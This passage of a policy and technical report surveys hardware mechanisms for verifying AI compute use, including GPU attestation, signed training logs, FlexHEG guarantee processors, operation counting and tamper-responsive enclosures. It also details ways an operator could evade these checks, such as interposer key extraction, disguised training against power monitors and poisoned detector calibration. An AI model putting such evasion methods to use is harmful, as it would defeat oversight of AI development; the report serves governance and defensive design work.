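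All of this assumes a customer who wants protection and a host who might attack. The company that promised only to answer its own customers' questions would be both customer and host, and it would control several of the safeguards. It decides whether to switch the mode on. According to Nvidia's release notes (2025), the driver accepts no work until attestation succeeds or the user manually marks the GPU as ready. Customers who skipped attestation would endanger only themselves, but a verifier could not rely on a safeguard that the operator can skip. Attestation also typically happens only once, at startup, so the verifier would have to demand fresh reports at times it chooses.

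Confidential computing also interferes with metering. Performance counters can leak information about a program, so the full confidential mode disables them. Nvidia offers a development mode that leaves them on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation. An operator of Hopper or Blackwell chips therefore cannot give a verifier both a passing attestation report and ordinary counter readings from the same session.

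The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, contrast trusted execution environments with purely cryptographic methods, which are much slower but do not require this trust. They also say that the security of these environments is hard to analyze and prove rigorously. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, found that the GPU kernel module was the only open-source component in Nvidia's system. They pieced the rest together from scattered documents and experiments, and could offer only informed speculation about some parts. A government that distrusts American companies would have to rely on a report whose key, firmware and approved values all came from an American company.

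### From one GPU to a whole rack

These reports have quickly come to cover more hardware. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described an early-access version that covered a single server with Intel or AMD CPUs. Two Nvidia documents from August 2025 give different limits for Blackwell. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe up to eight GPUs working for one confidential virtual machine, while the release notes list a limit of one as temporary. Nertney and Mandakolathur apparently describe the design, and the release notes the software that customers could install at the time. By 2026, Nvidia listed support for up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted links.

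The next generation, Rubin, extends the protection to a rack. Nvidia's *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* (2026) describes a single trusted execution environment covering the CPUs, GPUs and connections of the Vera Rubin NVL72. Attestation also covers the network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload. Nvidia's product page describes the machine as "now in full production."

| System | Most GPUs in one protected session | Links between GPUs |
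|---|---|---|
| Hopper server | 8 | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell server (HGX B200 or B300) | 8 | Encrypted |
| GB200 NVL72 (Blackwell GPUs with Grace CPUs) | None, because the Grace CPU lacks the feature | Not applicable |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted |

Confidential computing on a GPU also requires a CPU that supports it, and the CPU in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 does not. A verifier therefore could not get rack-wide reports from these machines, although Nvidia says its Blackwell racks underpin many of the largest AI deployments.

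A large training run uses thousands of GPUs, far more than the 72 in one rack. Nvidia's standard unit for bigger installations, the DGX SuperPOD, joins eight Rubin racks, with 576 GPUs in total. The verifier would need reports from every rack in a run, and evidence of which racks were working together. Connections between servers have been a weak point. In August 2025, Nvidia's confidential modes did not work with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card move data straight into GPU memory. Petrie and Aarne expected that Nvidia might have to change this anyway to make confidential computing efficient across several servers.

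Operators have commercial reasons to adopt the feature. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names eleven cloud providers that are adopting it, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. The feature also has little effect on speed, at least when a model is answering users' requests. Nvidia ran a language model with 397 billion parameters on a Blackwell server and measured a throughput loss of 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number and length of the requests. The tests did not include training.

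### Signed records of a training run

Suppose the company in the example now wants to train its own model and show that it used only approved data and stayed below an agreed size. Petrie and Aarne describe a method proposed by the company EQTY Lab. The hardware keys of the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software that the machine first loads, together with a new session key. The session key then signs any code or data that the machine loads later. The company gives the full logs to the auditor, who checks that the files match the signed hashes and that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers' keys.

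The auditor still has to read the code, because a hash only identifies a file and reveals nothing about its contents. From the code and data, the auditor can work out the size of the run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

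That is below the 10²⁵ operations at which, as Ansari notes, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

Few companies would hand their code and data to a foreign auditor. Petrie and Aarne suggest automating the check with software, so that the company receives a signed certificate of compliance and reveals nothing else. The software could block forbidden jobs, scan the code and usage data to infer what a job does, or test one narrow claim the company makes about the job. Both sides would first have to trust the software. Ruiloba Portilla lists three ways to establish that trust: an outside auditor can read it, several reviewers inside the company can sign it, or other trusted software can review it within a protected environment.

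Running every production server in confidential mode may be too expensive or impractical. Ruiloba Portilla describes a cheaper method in which ordinary servers keep untrusted logs, and a separate, protected group of machines re-runs a random sample of the logged work. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* records at random, the chance of missing every false one is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 300 checks, that chance is about 5% if 1% of the records are false, but 97% if only one in 10,000 is. Sampling is therefore much better at catching violations that require a lot of computing than those that require only a single short job.

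Neither method shows that the records are complete. The company could run its declared training in confidential mode during the day, restart the same GPUs in normal mode at night, and train something else without leaving a record. A verifier could compare the recorded hours with the hours in the month, but the GPUs might have been idle during the unrecorded hours.

Petrie and Aarne propose closing part of this gap with firmware licenses. The authorizer would renew a chip's license only after auditors had received evidence that the chip's recent use followed the rules. This would give the operator a reason to keep records, since chips without them would eventually stop working. The records would have to cover everything the chip did under its last license, so the firmware would also need a trustworthy measure of total use.

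### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Signed records can't be trusted if the operator can steal the keys that sign them. Nertney and Mandakolathur include software attacks and "basic physical attacks" among the threats that Nvidia's system should withstand. They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" and attempts to cut off service. Their example of a basic attack is an interposer, a device that sits between a component and its socket and intercepts the signals. One of their goals is to prevent interposers on memory or on the CPU's connection to the GPU from leaking data or code.

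Research published in 2025 showed that the CPUs in these systems fell short of that goal. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used an interposer on DDR5 memory, the type in current servers, to extract secret keys from processors running Intel's and AMD's protections. Their equipment cost less than $1,000. The stolen keys included some that sign attestation reports, so an attacker could make an unprotected GPU job look protected. Monfared and colleagues cite this work as a practical, low-cost break of Nvidia's confidential computing, although the weakness was in the CPUs it depends on.

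Two other attacks from 2025 worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory. At a similar cost, *WireTap* recovered an attestation key from Intel's SGX, an earlier protection for individual programs. *Battering RAM* used about $50 of equipment to get past both SGX and AMD's protection for virtual machines. Intel and AMD replied that their products' protection does not cover physical attacks of this kind.

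Cloud customers may accept that answer, because they can usually trust a large provider to keep strangers from tampering with its servers. It is much less reassuring when the suspect is the operator, who controls the room and employs the technicians. The verifier can require a separate report from every machine, which would force the operator to extract many keys, but an operator who had already spent billions of dollars on chips could easily afford the equipment to do so.

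Monfared and colleagues list several earlier attacks, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt, that broke SGX through software alone. Petrie and Aarne conclude that attested records may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. For verification between states, they suggest adding seals that reveal tampering and independent sensors, and having intelligence agencies look for signs of cheating.

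### Timing the chip from outside

Monfared and colleagues built and tested four timed puzzles that need no trusted hardware. The verifier checks both the answer and how long it took.

- **Hash puzzles.** The GPU searches for an input whose hash falls below a target. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the search takes 1/*p* tries on average.
- **Repeated squaring.** The GPU squares a large number, keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, and squares that again, many times over. Each step needs the previous result, so extra processors can't speed up a single chain.
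- **Matrix multiplication.** The GPU multiplies large matrices in the same circuits that AI models use most.
- **Memory checks.** The verifier fills most of the GPU's memory with random data. At an unpredictable moment, it asks for a hash that depends on scattered parts of that data and on a fresh random number.

The verifier can check a matrix product without repeating the whole calculation. To test whether *A* × *B* = *C*, it picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. A wrong product passes each test with a probability of at most 1/2, so it passes all five tests used in the study with a probability of at most 1/32. For the study's matrices, which have 32,768 rows and columns, the five tests take roughly 2,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication.

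Luck affects how long each hash puzzle takes. The solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. After 100 puzzles, the average is still uncertain by about 10%, so a small hidden job could be mistaken for bad luck. Repeated squaring gave much steadier times.

Monfared and colleagues ran the hash and squaring probes on an Nvidia T4, an older and much smaller chip, and the other two on an H100. Running a language model at the same time slowed the answers, and larger models generally slowed them more. The memory check produced the clearest result. It used 60 gigabytes of random data, and answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead of the GPU's. A 72-billion-parameter model did not fit in the GPU's memory beside the data and pushed part of it out, which caused a visible delay.

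Each probe takes resources from an honest operator's work. The three computing probes ran continuously, drew extra power, and noticeably slowed the language models. The memory check had little effect on speed or power but took up three-quarters of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. A forbidden job small enough to fit in the remaining quarter might not displace any of the check's data.

The study reports no rates of false alarms or missed detections, and sets no threshold for how late an answer must be to count as suspicious. It also tested only whether the GPU was busy, not whether it was training a model or answering users' questions. If a company openly uses its chips to serve customers, finding a GPU busy doesn't show that it is training a model. The probes would be more useful for checking a claim that certain chips are idle.

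An operator might also have another chip answer the verifier's challenge. To prevent this, Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences in the GPU's arithmetic. These differences identify only the model of GPU, so they would expose a different type of processor but not an identical spare. If the verifier challenged all the declared chips at the same moment, the operator would need an undeclared spare for every chip it was secretly using.

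## Separate checking processors on the board

Firmware licenses and confidential computing both run on processors that large chip companies design and keep mostly secret. A government that distrusts those companies might prefer FlexHEG, with its separate guarantee processor and secure enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents the combination as a substitute for a neutral inspector, since rival states may never agree on who should fill that role.

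*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) places FlexHEG on a spectrum that also includes confidential computing. Both encrypt data and sign statements about the workload. FlexHEG differs mainly in moving the checks to hardware that outsiders can examine.

### What the guarantee processor does

In the fullest version, the guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else. It reads the instructions and data going in, the results coming out, and some of the chip's internal state, such as memory snapshots and usage figures. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) caution that nobody can fully trust what a secret or very complicated chip reports about itself. They argue that, at a minimum, the guarantee processor could rely on the traffic that passes through it and on its own clock.

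It then computes whether the work satisfies a rule. Suppose the company in the example trains a model under a limit on total operations. The guarantee processors on its chips would build a detailed record of the training run and reduce it to one signed statement that training the model with a certain hash took fewer than a certain number of operations. The company could give the verifier this statement without revealing its code, its data or the exact operation count.

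Like any root of trust, the guarantee processor must keep its signing key secret from the operator. It must also protect the operator's data and the keys that encrypt it. Attackers can sometimes work out a key from small variations in the time or power that a calculation takes, so the circuits that handle keys have to hide these variations. The processor also needs a random number generator to make new keys, a reliable clock for rules that involve dates or durations, and enough storage for months of logs.

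### Auditing and updating a small processor

Like the guarantee chiplet, a guarantee processor on the board would give auditors one small, published design to study. It can be simple because speed matters less than in an AI chip. Its designers could start from an existing open design. Ansari mentions a recommendation to build on OpenTitan or Caliptra, which are both designs for the small security processors that serve as roots of trust.

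A factory could depart from the published plans, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors pick finished processors at random, scan them, and compare the scans with the plans. Another option is to run the checks on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of many similar blocks that its user configures after manufacture. Extra circuits may be easier to spot in its regular structure. The parties can also arrange the same logic on the FPGA in different ways, which would defeat many kinds of hidden circuit.

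Rival states could also each supply a processor. Three processors from different manufacturers would run the same instructions and act on a majority vote, so one with a backdoor could not approve a forbidden job by itself. Voting would do less to protect the operator's data, because all three processors would read it and a backdoor in any of them might leak it.

The parties will probably want to change the rules as AI develops. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, *n* parties each hold a signing key, and the processor accepts new code only if at least *k* have signed it. With five states and a threshold of four, no single state could impose or block a rule. The parties could set a lower threshold for adjusting a number within an agreed range than for replacing the whole program.

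To stop operators from declining updates, each periodic license could specify the oldest version of the code that may run. If licenses last three months, operators can delay an update by three months at most. Operators may also fear that the signing parties will keep tightening the rules. A possible safeguard is to let operators always return to a basic set of rules, such as a maximum cluster size. However, the parties then could not force operators to fix a security flaw in the version of the code with those rules.

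### A plug-in card, a management module or a network card

A third party could add a guarantee processor at any of several places outside the AI chip. The table compares three of these places, assuming the operator can open the server.

| Place | Data it can read | Feeding it false data | Disconnecting it | Could a third party build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in card | GPU memory, if the GPU allows access | Possible, because readings cross several other components | Easy, because the GPU works without it | Yes, with the least change to the server |
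| Management module | Power use and other board readings, and perhaps GPU memory | Possible, because the job's data takes another route | Easy to swap for an ordinary module | Yes, to a published standard |
| Network card | Traffic to other pods, and perhaps GPU memory | Hard for traffic, easier for memory readings | Cuts the GPU off from other pods, but not from its own | Yes, but it has to match the speed and software of the operator's network |

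The plug-in card would use PCIe, the standard connection for adding devices to a computer. Each tray of the NVL72 has eight PCIe slots for storage drives, and some may be empty. The card would request parts of the GPU's memory, and a skilled operator might arrange for it to receive the contents of an innocent job instead. The card could make this harder by repeating some of the calculations, because the false contents would then have to be consistent with each other. Petrie and Aarne leave open whether designers can make forgery harder with every operation.

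Management controllers are traditionally part of the server's main board. A newer standard, the Datacenter Secure Control Module, puts the controller on a replaceable module. The NVL72's version is 10% smaller than the standard module but has the same electrical connections. AI jobs do not depend on this module for speed, so a data center could change it with little disruption.

If the operator removed a plug-in card or installed an ordinary management module, the GPU could run unobserved. The verifier would therefore have to treat missing reports as a warning. Petrie and Aarne suggest that hardware that has to report tampering should send a regular "all OK" signal, and that the verifier should investigate whenever the signal doesn't arrive. The same routine could reveal a missing guarantee processor, but only after the operator had been able to use the GPU unobserved for some time.

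A network card is harder to do without because it carries the traffic between pods. Petrie and Aarne consider it the most promising component for a third party to modify. Using the card as a security boundary has a commercial precedent, since Amazon already uses its own network cards, called Nitro, to keep customers' virtual machines apart. But the largest cloud companies have built their own systems for configuring and encrypting their networks, which would be expensive to replace. An outside company could design the card without the GPU maker's help, but would still need the data center's cooperation to install it.

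### The interlock step by step

An interlock puts the guarantee processor in the path of all data entering or leaving the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne describe how a group of these processors would set up a job on many machines.

1. The operator declares which devices need to send data to which others, using each device's identity number.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the peers it will send data to.
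3. It obtains the peers' public keys, either from a stored table or from an outside authority. The authority can refuse a connection or limit its speed and duration.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key with each approved peer's public key and sends it to that peer.
6. Each peer decrypts its copy and, if the rules require it, checks that the authority has approved the sender. It then uses the session key to decrypt the data that follows.

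An operator who secretly ran a cable to an undeclared pod would gain little, because the chips there could not decrypt the data they received. If the rules require the outside authority's approval, the verifier also learns the layout of every cluster before work begins and could use this to cap the number of chips in a job.

Each device uses one session key for all its peers, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. But an attacker who breaks into one device obtains the session keys of every device that sends data to it, and could then read their messages or forge new ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally use its private key to sign a hash of its past messages. This would expose forgeries but not eavesdropping. Network switches that combine the results of several chips in transit cannot do so with encrypted data, so they would need guarantee processors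 of their own.

The encryption needs about 75 simple operations per byte, by Petrie and Aarne's estimate. For a network card that handles 0.1 terabytes per second:

75 × 10¹¹ = 7.5 × 10¹² operations per second

(7.5 × 10¹²) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 0.4% of an H100's capacity

Encrypting the H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3%. The GPU doesn't need to encrypt traffic at the network card, because modern cards have dedicated circuits for it.

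Encryption controls which machines exchange data, but the verifier may also need to know what they compute. The developer could declare each operation as the chip performs it, such as multiplying two blocks of memory. The guarantee processor would then recompute a random part of the result. The declarations form a compute graph, a record of the operations that produced each piece of data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that one chip would generate about 10 kilobytes of declarations per second. At that rate, 100,000 chips would generate 1 gigabyte per second. That is too much for each guarantee processor to store the whole graph, so they would have to divide the checking or keep summaries.

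Developers would have less work if software inferred the type of job from its power use, memory use and communication patterns. This method would sometimes flag permitted work, and an overt cheater could keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passed. A covert cheater would face a further risk, because the verifier could later improve the software and rerun it on old logs.

### Counting operations across many chips

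Ordinary accounting can fail to enforce a limit on the operations used to train a model, because a company could say it used 80% of its chips to answer customers' queries and 20% for training when it used all of them to train one model. Petrie and Aarne propose counting every operation that could have influenced a piece of data, whatever the company calls the job.

1. The operator turns each chip off for long enough to clear its memory, then turns it on again.
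2. The chip's guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets its count of operations to zero. The count rises as the chip works.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log, which lists a count for every session it knows about.
4. The receiving processor adds any new sessions to its own log. If both logs list the same session, it keeps the higher count.

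Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the messages carried only running totals, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With full logs, B returns separate entries of 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. Chip A already has the first entry, so it adds only the second and gets the correct total of 3,000.

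Each entry takes 28 bytes, 16 to identify the session and 12 to hold the count, so the log for a million chips is about 28 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small beside the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. However, sending it at 0.1 terabytes per second would take about 0.3 milliseconds, which could add up if the chips exchanged many small messages. Some devices could shorten the logs by summarizing groups of chips.

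If each chip's count is accurate, the total is an upper limit, because A's log adds B's whole count even when A receives only a single number from B. A chip that answered customers in the morning and trained a model in the afternoon would add the morning's operations to the model's total unless the operator restarted the chip in between. The total can be too low if a chip's count is wrong. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking that count from performance counters, the code sent to the chip, or power use, and an operator may be able to falsify some of these.

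The company could also evade the limit by saving a half-trained model to a file, restarting the chips, and loading the file as though it were ordinary training data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor would hash all data from outside the cluster and record its size. The operator would have to show that an auditor had inspected the data, or that it had existed for a certain time. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations and the required wait were three months, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs with nine waits between them, for a total wait of 27 months.

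Customers cannot wait three months for an answer, so small amounts of unexplained data would have to enter freely, up to some total. That total would be hard to set for a popular service. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, as much as 140 million customer messages of one kilobyte each.

### The traffic a network card misses

The method assumes that all data passing between chips goes through an interlock. With the guarantee processor on a network card, this is not true inside a pod. A fast network card carries 800 gigabits per second:

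800 ÷ 8 = 100 gigabytes, or 0.1 terabytes, per second

The NVLink connections between a Blackwell chip and the rest of its pod carry 0.9 terabytes per second in each direction, nine times as much as the network card. (Nvidia's figure of 1.8 terabytes per second adds both directions together.) Sending the 140-gigabyte model to another chip would take 1.4 seconds through the network card. Over NVLink, it would take about 0.16 seconds, and the card would not record the transfer.

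This gap could make the count badly wrong. If each card kept a log only for the GPU beside it, the operator could bring data in through one card, have all 72 chips work on it, and send the result out with only one chip's operations counted. The solution is to treat the pod as one unit, with all its network cards sharing a log that counts everything the 72 chips had done since their last restart toward any outgoing data. Without trustworthy counts from inside the pod, the verifier could assume that every chip had run at full speed. An honest operator's totals would then be too high, and the enclosure would have to surround the whole pod.

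The cards still could not detect a job that stays inside one pod, but the pod's speed limits how large such a job can be. At the H100's speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, 72 chips perform 1.4 × 10¹⁷ per second and would need about 26 months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Chips five times as fast would still need more than five months. Checks at the network card are therefore much better suited to rules about the largest training runs, which need many pods, than to a ban on briefly training an existing model further. To cover traffic inside the pod, the guarantee processor would have to move into the NVLink switches or the chip's package, which would almost certainly require Nvidia's help.

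### Prototypes and progress in 2026

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts, with open hardware and software. Each unit was to cost less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. The team wanted something that other researchers could improve and did not expect it to meet all the security requirements. The power-measuring FlexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention in 2025 is easy to add to existing hardware, but it is not an interlock because it does not read the job's data or control which chips exchange it.

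Power measurements can reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, answering requests and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, the step that changes the model's weights. This step depends mostly on memory speed, so the chip briefly draws less power.

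Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded four ways of disguising training, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. They tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed ordinary requests with short updates to a small set of added weights, and the software caught it only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. An extra rule that looked for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The tests used a single GPU, and Gargiulo and Kulp do not claim that their four disguises fully test what an adversary could do.

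One recommendation is that the auditor use its own probe to measure power, because the operator's software controls the GPU's power readings and could replay old ones. A guarantee processor on the management module would have the same problem if it relied on those readings, so it would need its own sensor.

A trusted sensor can still give the wrong answer if the operator interferes with its setup. Kimpson's detector learned what declared work looks like from recordings on the operator's chip, and used 340 five-second stretches to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to those stretches, the detector missed every part of one disguised training run. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no warning. To prevent this, someone the verifier trusts would have to control the chip during those first recordings.

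The British research agency ARIA commissioned the 2025 FlexHEG reports. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, is now a director of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, and her work includes hardware guarantees. In the United States, MMEC's *FACTSHEET GUARD 2026* (2026) announces a prototype of a secure GPU module for military and commercial use outside data centers. The module is meant to protect the GPU from outside interference, which is related to what FlexHEG needs, but it is not meant to check whether the owner complies with a rule.

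IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls for a three-year program, costing around $30 million, to develop a mature FlexHEG prototype and demonstrate it in realistic conditions. Industry would then take over. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and that creating a system to describe and check compute graphs would take about 20. In 2025, they thought data centers could have the finished device within two to four years if it fitted easily into existing machines. Otherwise, data centers would have to wait until chip designers built it into a new generation of chips.

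## Tamper-protecting enclosures, from one chip to a shipping container

An operator who can open a server may be able to disconnect a guarantee processor or feed it false information, so FlexHEG adds a secure enclosure. Depending on the design, breaking through the enclosure leaves damage an inspector can see, triggers a reaction inside, or destroys a key the hardware needs. O'Gara and colleagues reserve the term "tamper-proof" for measures that no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to defeat. By that definition, probably no current enclosure is tamper-proof, since Petrie and Aarne think a state could break into the best ones. They add that the cost of opening each one is hard to estimate.

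### Seals and cameras

A seal is an object or coating that is hard to remove and replace without leaving signs. An inspector might cover a screw with glue and glitter, photograph the random pattern, and compare it with the photograph on the next visit to see whether anyone has turned the screw. Harack and colleagues mention glitter and photographs as a low-tech way to identify chips for a registry. Cameras can monitor the hardware between visits, and data centers typically have them already. The operator gives up little privacy, because a seal collects no data from the chips.

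Nuclear inspectors already use both methods. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting them to AI data centers would take 2 to 10 person-years, with usable results in one to three years. People have apparently found ways to defeat some Cold War seals. Still, defeating the seals on a large share of the machines in a building full of cameras would be much harder than defeating one seal.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates checking chips for tampering as easy if the chips are already tamper-evident. Without a seal, an inspector would have to examine the chip itself. According to Harack and colleagues, no known technique can image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip without destroying it.

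### Meshes that detect a break-in

A tamper-responsive enclosure needs sensors that run continuously. In a common design, a fine conductor zigzags through the walls, and a circuit inside measures its resistance or capacitance (its ability to hold electric charge). A drill that breaks or displaces the conductor changes the reading. When the reading passes a threshold, the circuit erases the keys.

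Some attacks don't touch the mesh, so designers can add sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage glitches and sudden temperature changes. Another method broadcasts radio waves inside the enclosure and measures their reflections. This monitors the whole interior as well as the walls, but Petrie and Aarne note that the prototype's tests used only metal probes. They also suggest letting several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't disable the system at a single point.

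The sensors need power even when the machine is off, because an attacker could otherwise unplug the machine, open the enclosure, and restore the power afterward. A battery can keep the sensors running, but it has to last from the day the enclosure leaves a trusted factory. O'Gara and colleagues suggest supplying power during shipment too, as shippers do for refrigerated goods.

Erasing the keys protects secrets but may leave the chip usable. To disable the chip as well, the enclosure could discharge large capacitors into it and burn out its circuits. Unlike antifuses, which have to be part of the chip's original design, this method requires no change to the die, so it would suit existing chips. A more experimental option is to coat the die with nanothermite, which burns very hot when a small electrical pulse ignites it.

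### Keys that depend on the barrier

A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns small, random differences between manufactured objects into a secret key. Many chips derive such a key from their own memory cells, but this doesn't protect the rest of the hardware from tampering. To protect an enclosure, a PUF has to derive the key from the enclosure's barrier.

*Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) studies a foil that wraps around a whole circuit board. The foil has two layers of electrodes and two of electrical shielding. No two foils have exactly the same capacitances.

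1. After assembly, a circuit inside the foil measures hundreds of capacitances and derives a key from them.
2. It stores "helper data," which will allow it to correct small errors later. An attacker may read this data, so it should reveal nothing about the key.
3. The key encrypts the device's other secrets. When the power goes off, the key disappears.
4. At the next start, the circuit measures the foil again, corrects small changes with the helper data, and recovers the same key.
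5. If someone has drilled through the foil, too many values have changed. The circuit gets the wrong key, and the secrets stay encrypted.

The foil therefore needs no battery while the device is off. Once the device is running, the recovered key is in its memory, so the circuit has to switch to active monitoring and erase the key if it detects a break-in. Recovering a key can take seconds, but some attacks require a response within milliseconds.

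Heat, humidity and age also change the capacitances. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a "dilemma" between sensitivity to attacks and tolerance of environmental changes. Engineers want devices to fail to recover the correct key in fewer than one in a million starts, or even one in a billion. At one in a million, a data center with 7,200 foils that restarted every device weekly would see about one failure every three years. But the more change the error correction tolerates, the more of the foil an attacker can destroy and still recover the key.

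Maringer and Hiller calculate how much damage a break-in must do to protect the key. A foil with 1,400 measured capacitances can achieve 128-bit security, so an attacker would need about 2¹²⁸ guesses. For this, the break-in must destroy 18% of the values if the attacker can read the rest only digitally, or 36% if the attacker can take analog measurements. They also prove that one published design must either leak information through its helper data or be insecure in some other way.

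A PUF is also vulnerable while the circuit reads the foil and rebuilds the key, because the values pass through wires and registers that an attacker might probe. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the parts so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the PUF.

### Past conduct and future conduct

Suppose the company that promised only to answer customers' questions has a sealed power probe on each server. If an inspector finds the seals intact at the end of the month, the verifier can trust that month's recordings, provided nobody can defeat the seals unnoticed. The seals are evidence of past conduct, but they do not stop the company from breaking them the next day and training whatever it likes. The next inspection would reveal the damage.

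Enforcing a promise about future conduct requires an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can remove the controls. An enclosure that only erases the signing key stops the operator from producing false evidence with that device, but may leave the operator with a working chip. A state that has openly left a treaty would hardly care about losing the ability to prove compliance.

A PUF can support a promise about the future only if it encrypts something the chip cannot run without, such as its firmware or the settings that tune its circuits. Petrie and Aarne point out that every chip of the same model may use the same firmware, so an attacker with one copy could revive all the chips, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy.

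### The precedent of FIPS 140 Level 4

Banks and governments have used tamper-responsive devices for decades to protect encryption keys. FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, covers both these devices and software that does the same job. The current version, FIPS 140-3, sets different physical requirements at each level, according to a summary by the testing laboratory atsec (2019). Level 1 requires only production-grade parts. Level 2 adds an opaque covering that shows tampering. At Level 3, the module must also detect and respond to the opening of its covers and doors.

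AMD's *Physical Security* explains that at Level 4, detection and response must cover the entire enclosure. Drilling through a blank wall should therefore trigger them too. The module must also protect itself when its voltage or temperature leaves the normal range, and resist attempts to cause errors.

Few products reach this level. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Petrie and Aarne knew of no publicly reported break of these devices, though researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM card by exploiting its software, without needing to open it. The manufacturers publish little about how their protections work, which may help against thieves but would make it hard for a rival government to trust the enclosure.

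NIST, the US standards agency, listed 771 active certificates of all kinds in early December 2026. Recent additions include Private Machines' ENFORCER R2 and Nvidia's H100. The list does not give levels for these two, so the H100's certificate does not show that the chip has a Level 4 enclosure.

NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) covers the IBM 4770, a plug-in card that met Level 4 of the older FIPS 140-2 (the certificate's sunset date passed in September 2026). The PCIe standard lets a card draw up to 75 watts from its slot, while an Nvidia B200, a single Blackwell AI chip, gives off up to 1,200 watts. A small, cool circuit can sit behind a continuous wall, but an AI chip's enclosure must let heat out without letting tools in. O'Gara and colleagues add that much of the research on hardware security concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, and that adapting enclosures to AI chips may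 take substantial work.

### One chip, one board, one rack or one container

In the basic FlexHEG design, Petrie and colleagues put one AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor in each enclosure, but they also allow several chips to share an enclosure. The table compares four enclosure sizes, using the board and rack from Nvidia's NVL72.

| Enclosure | Attack surface | Cooling | Repairs | A false alarm stops | Data to encrypt at the boundary |
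|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip and its memory | Small, but every chip needs its own barrier | Heat crosses a thin wall, or coolant passes through it | Replace the whole unit | One GPU | All traffic with other chips |
| One board | Larger, with the wiring between chips inside | Coolant or air passes through the wall | Replace the board | Two GPUs | Traffic with the rest of the pod and the network |
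| One rack or pod | One breach exposes 72 GPUs | Coolant for the whole rack passes through the wall | Keep spares inside, or open it under supervision | 72 GPUs | Traffic with other pods, storage and the internet |
| Shipping container | One breach exposes one or more pods | Like a rack, but at an unknown site | Return it to an inspection site | One or more pods | Everything that leaves the container |

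Tampering behind a chip-sized barrier would probably require advanced tools such as a focused ion beam, and the manufacturer could add the barrier early in the supply chain. A rack-sized barrier has more seams and openings, and an attacker needs to defeat only one of them. But it is easier to deploy because it can follow standard rack dimensions and doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the two, so that an attacker would have to get equipment through the outer barrier before starting on the inner one.

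Rack-sized enclosures have a partial precedent in ordinary security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks for systems that process protected models, in buildings with controlled entry. Shielding blocks radio signals that could leak secrets. These measures protect the operator from outsiders, but an operator with the keys could open the rack, so a verifier would need seals or sensors that the operator doesn't control.

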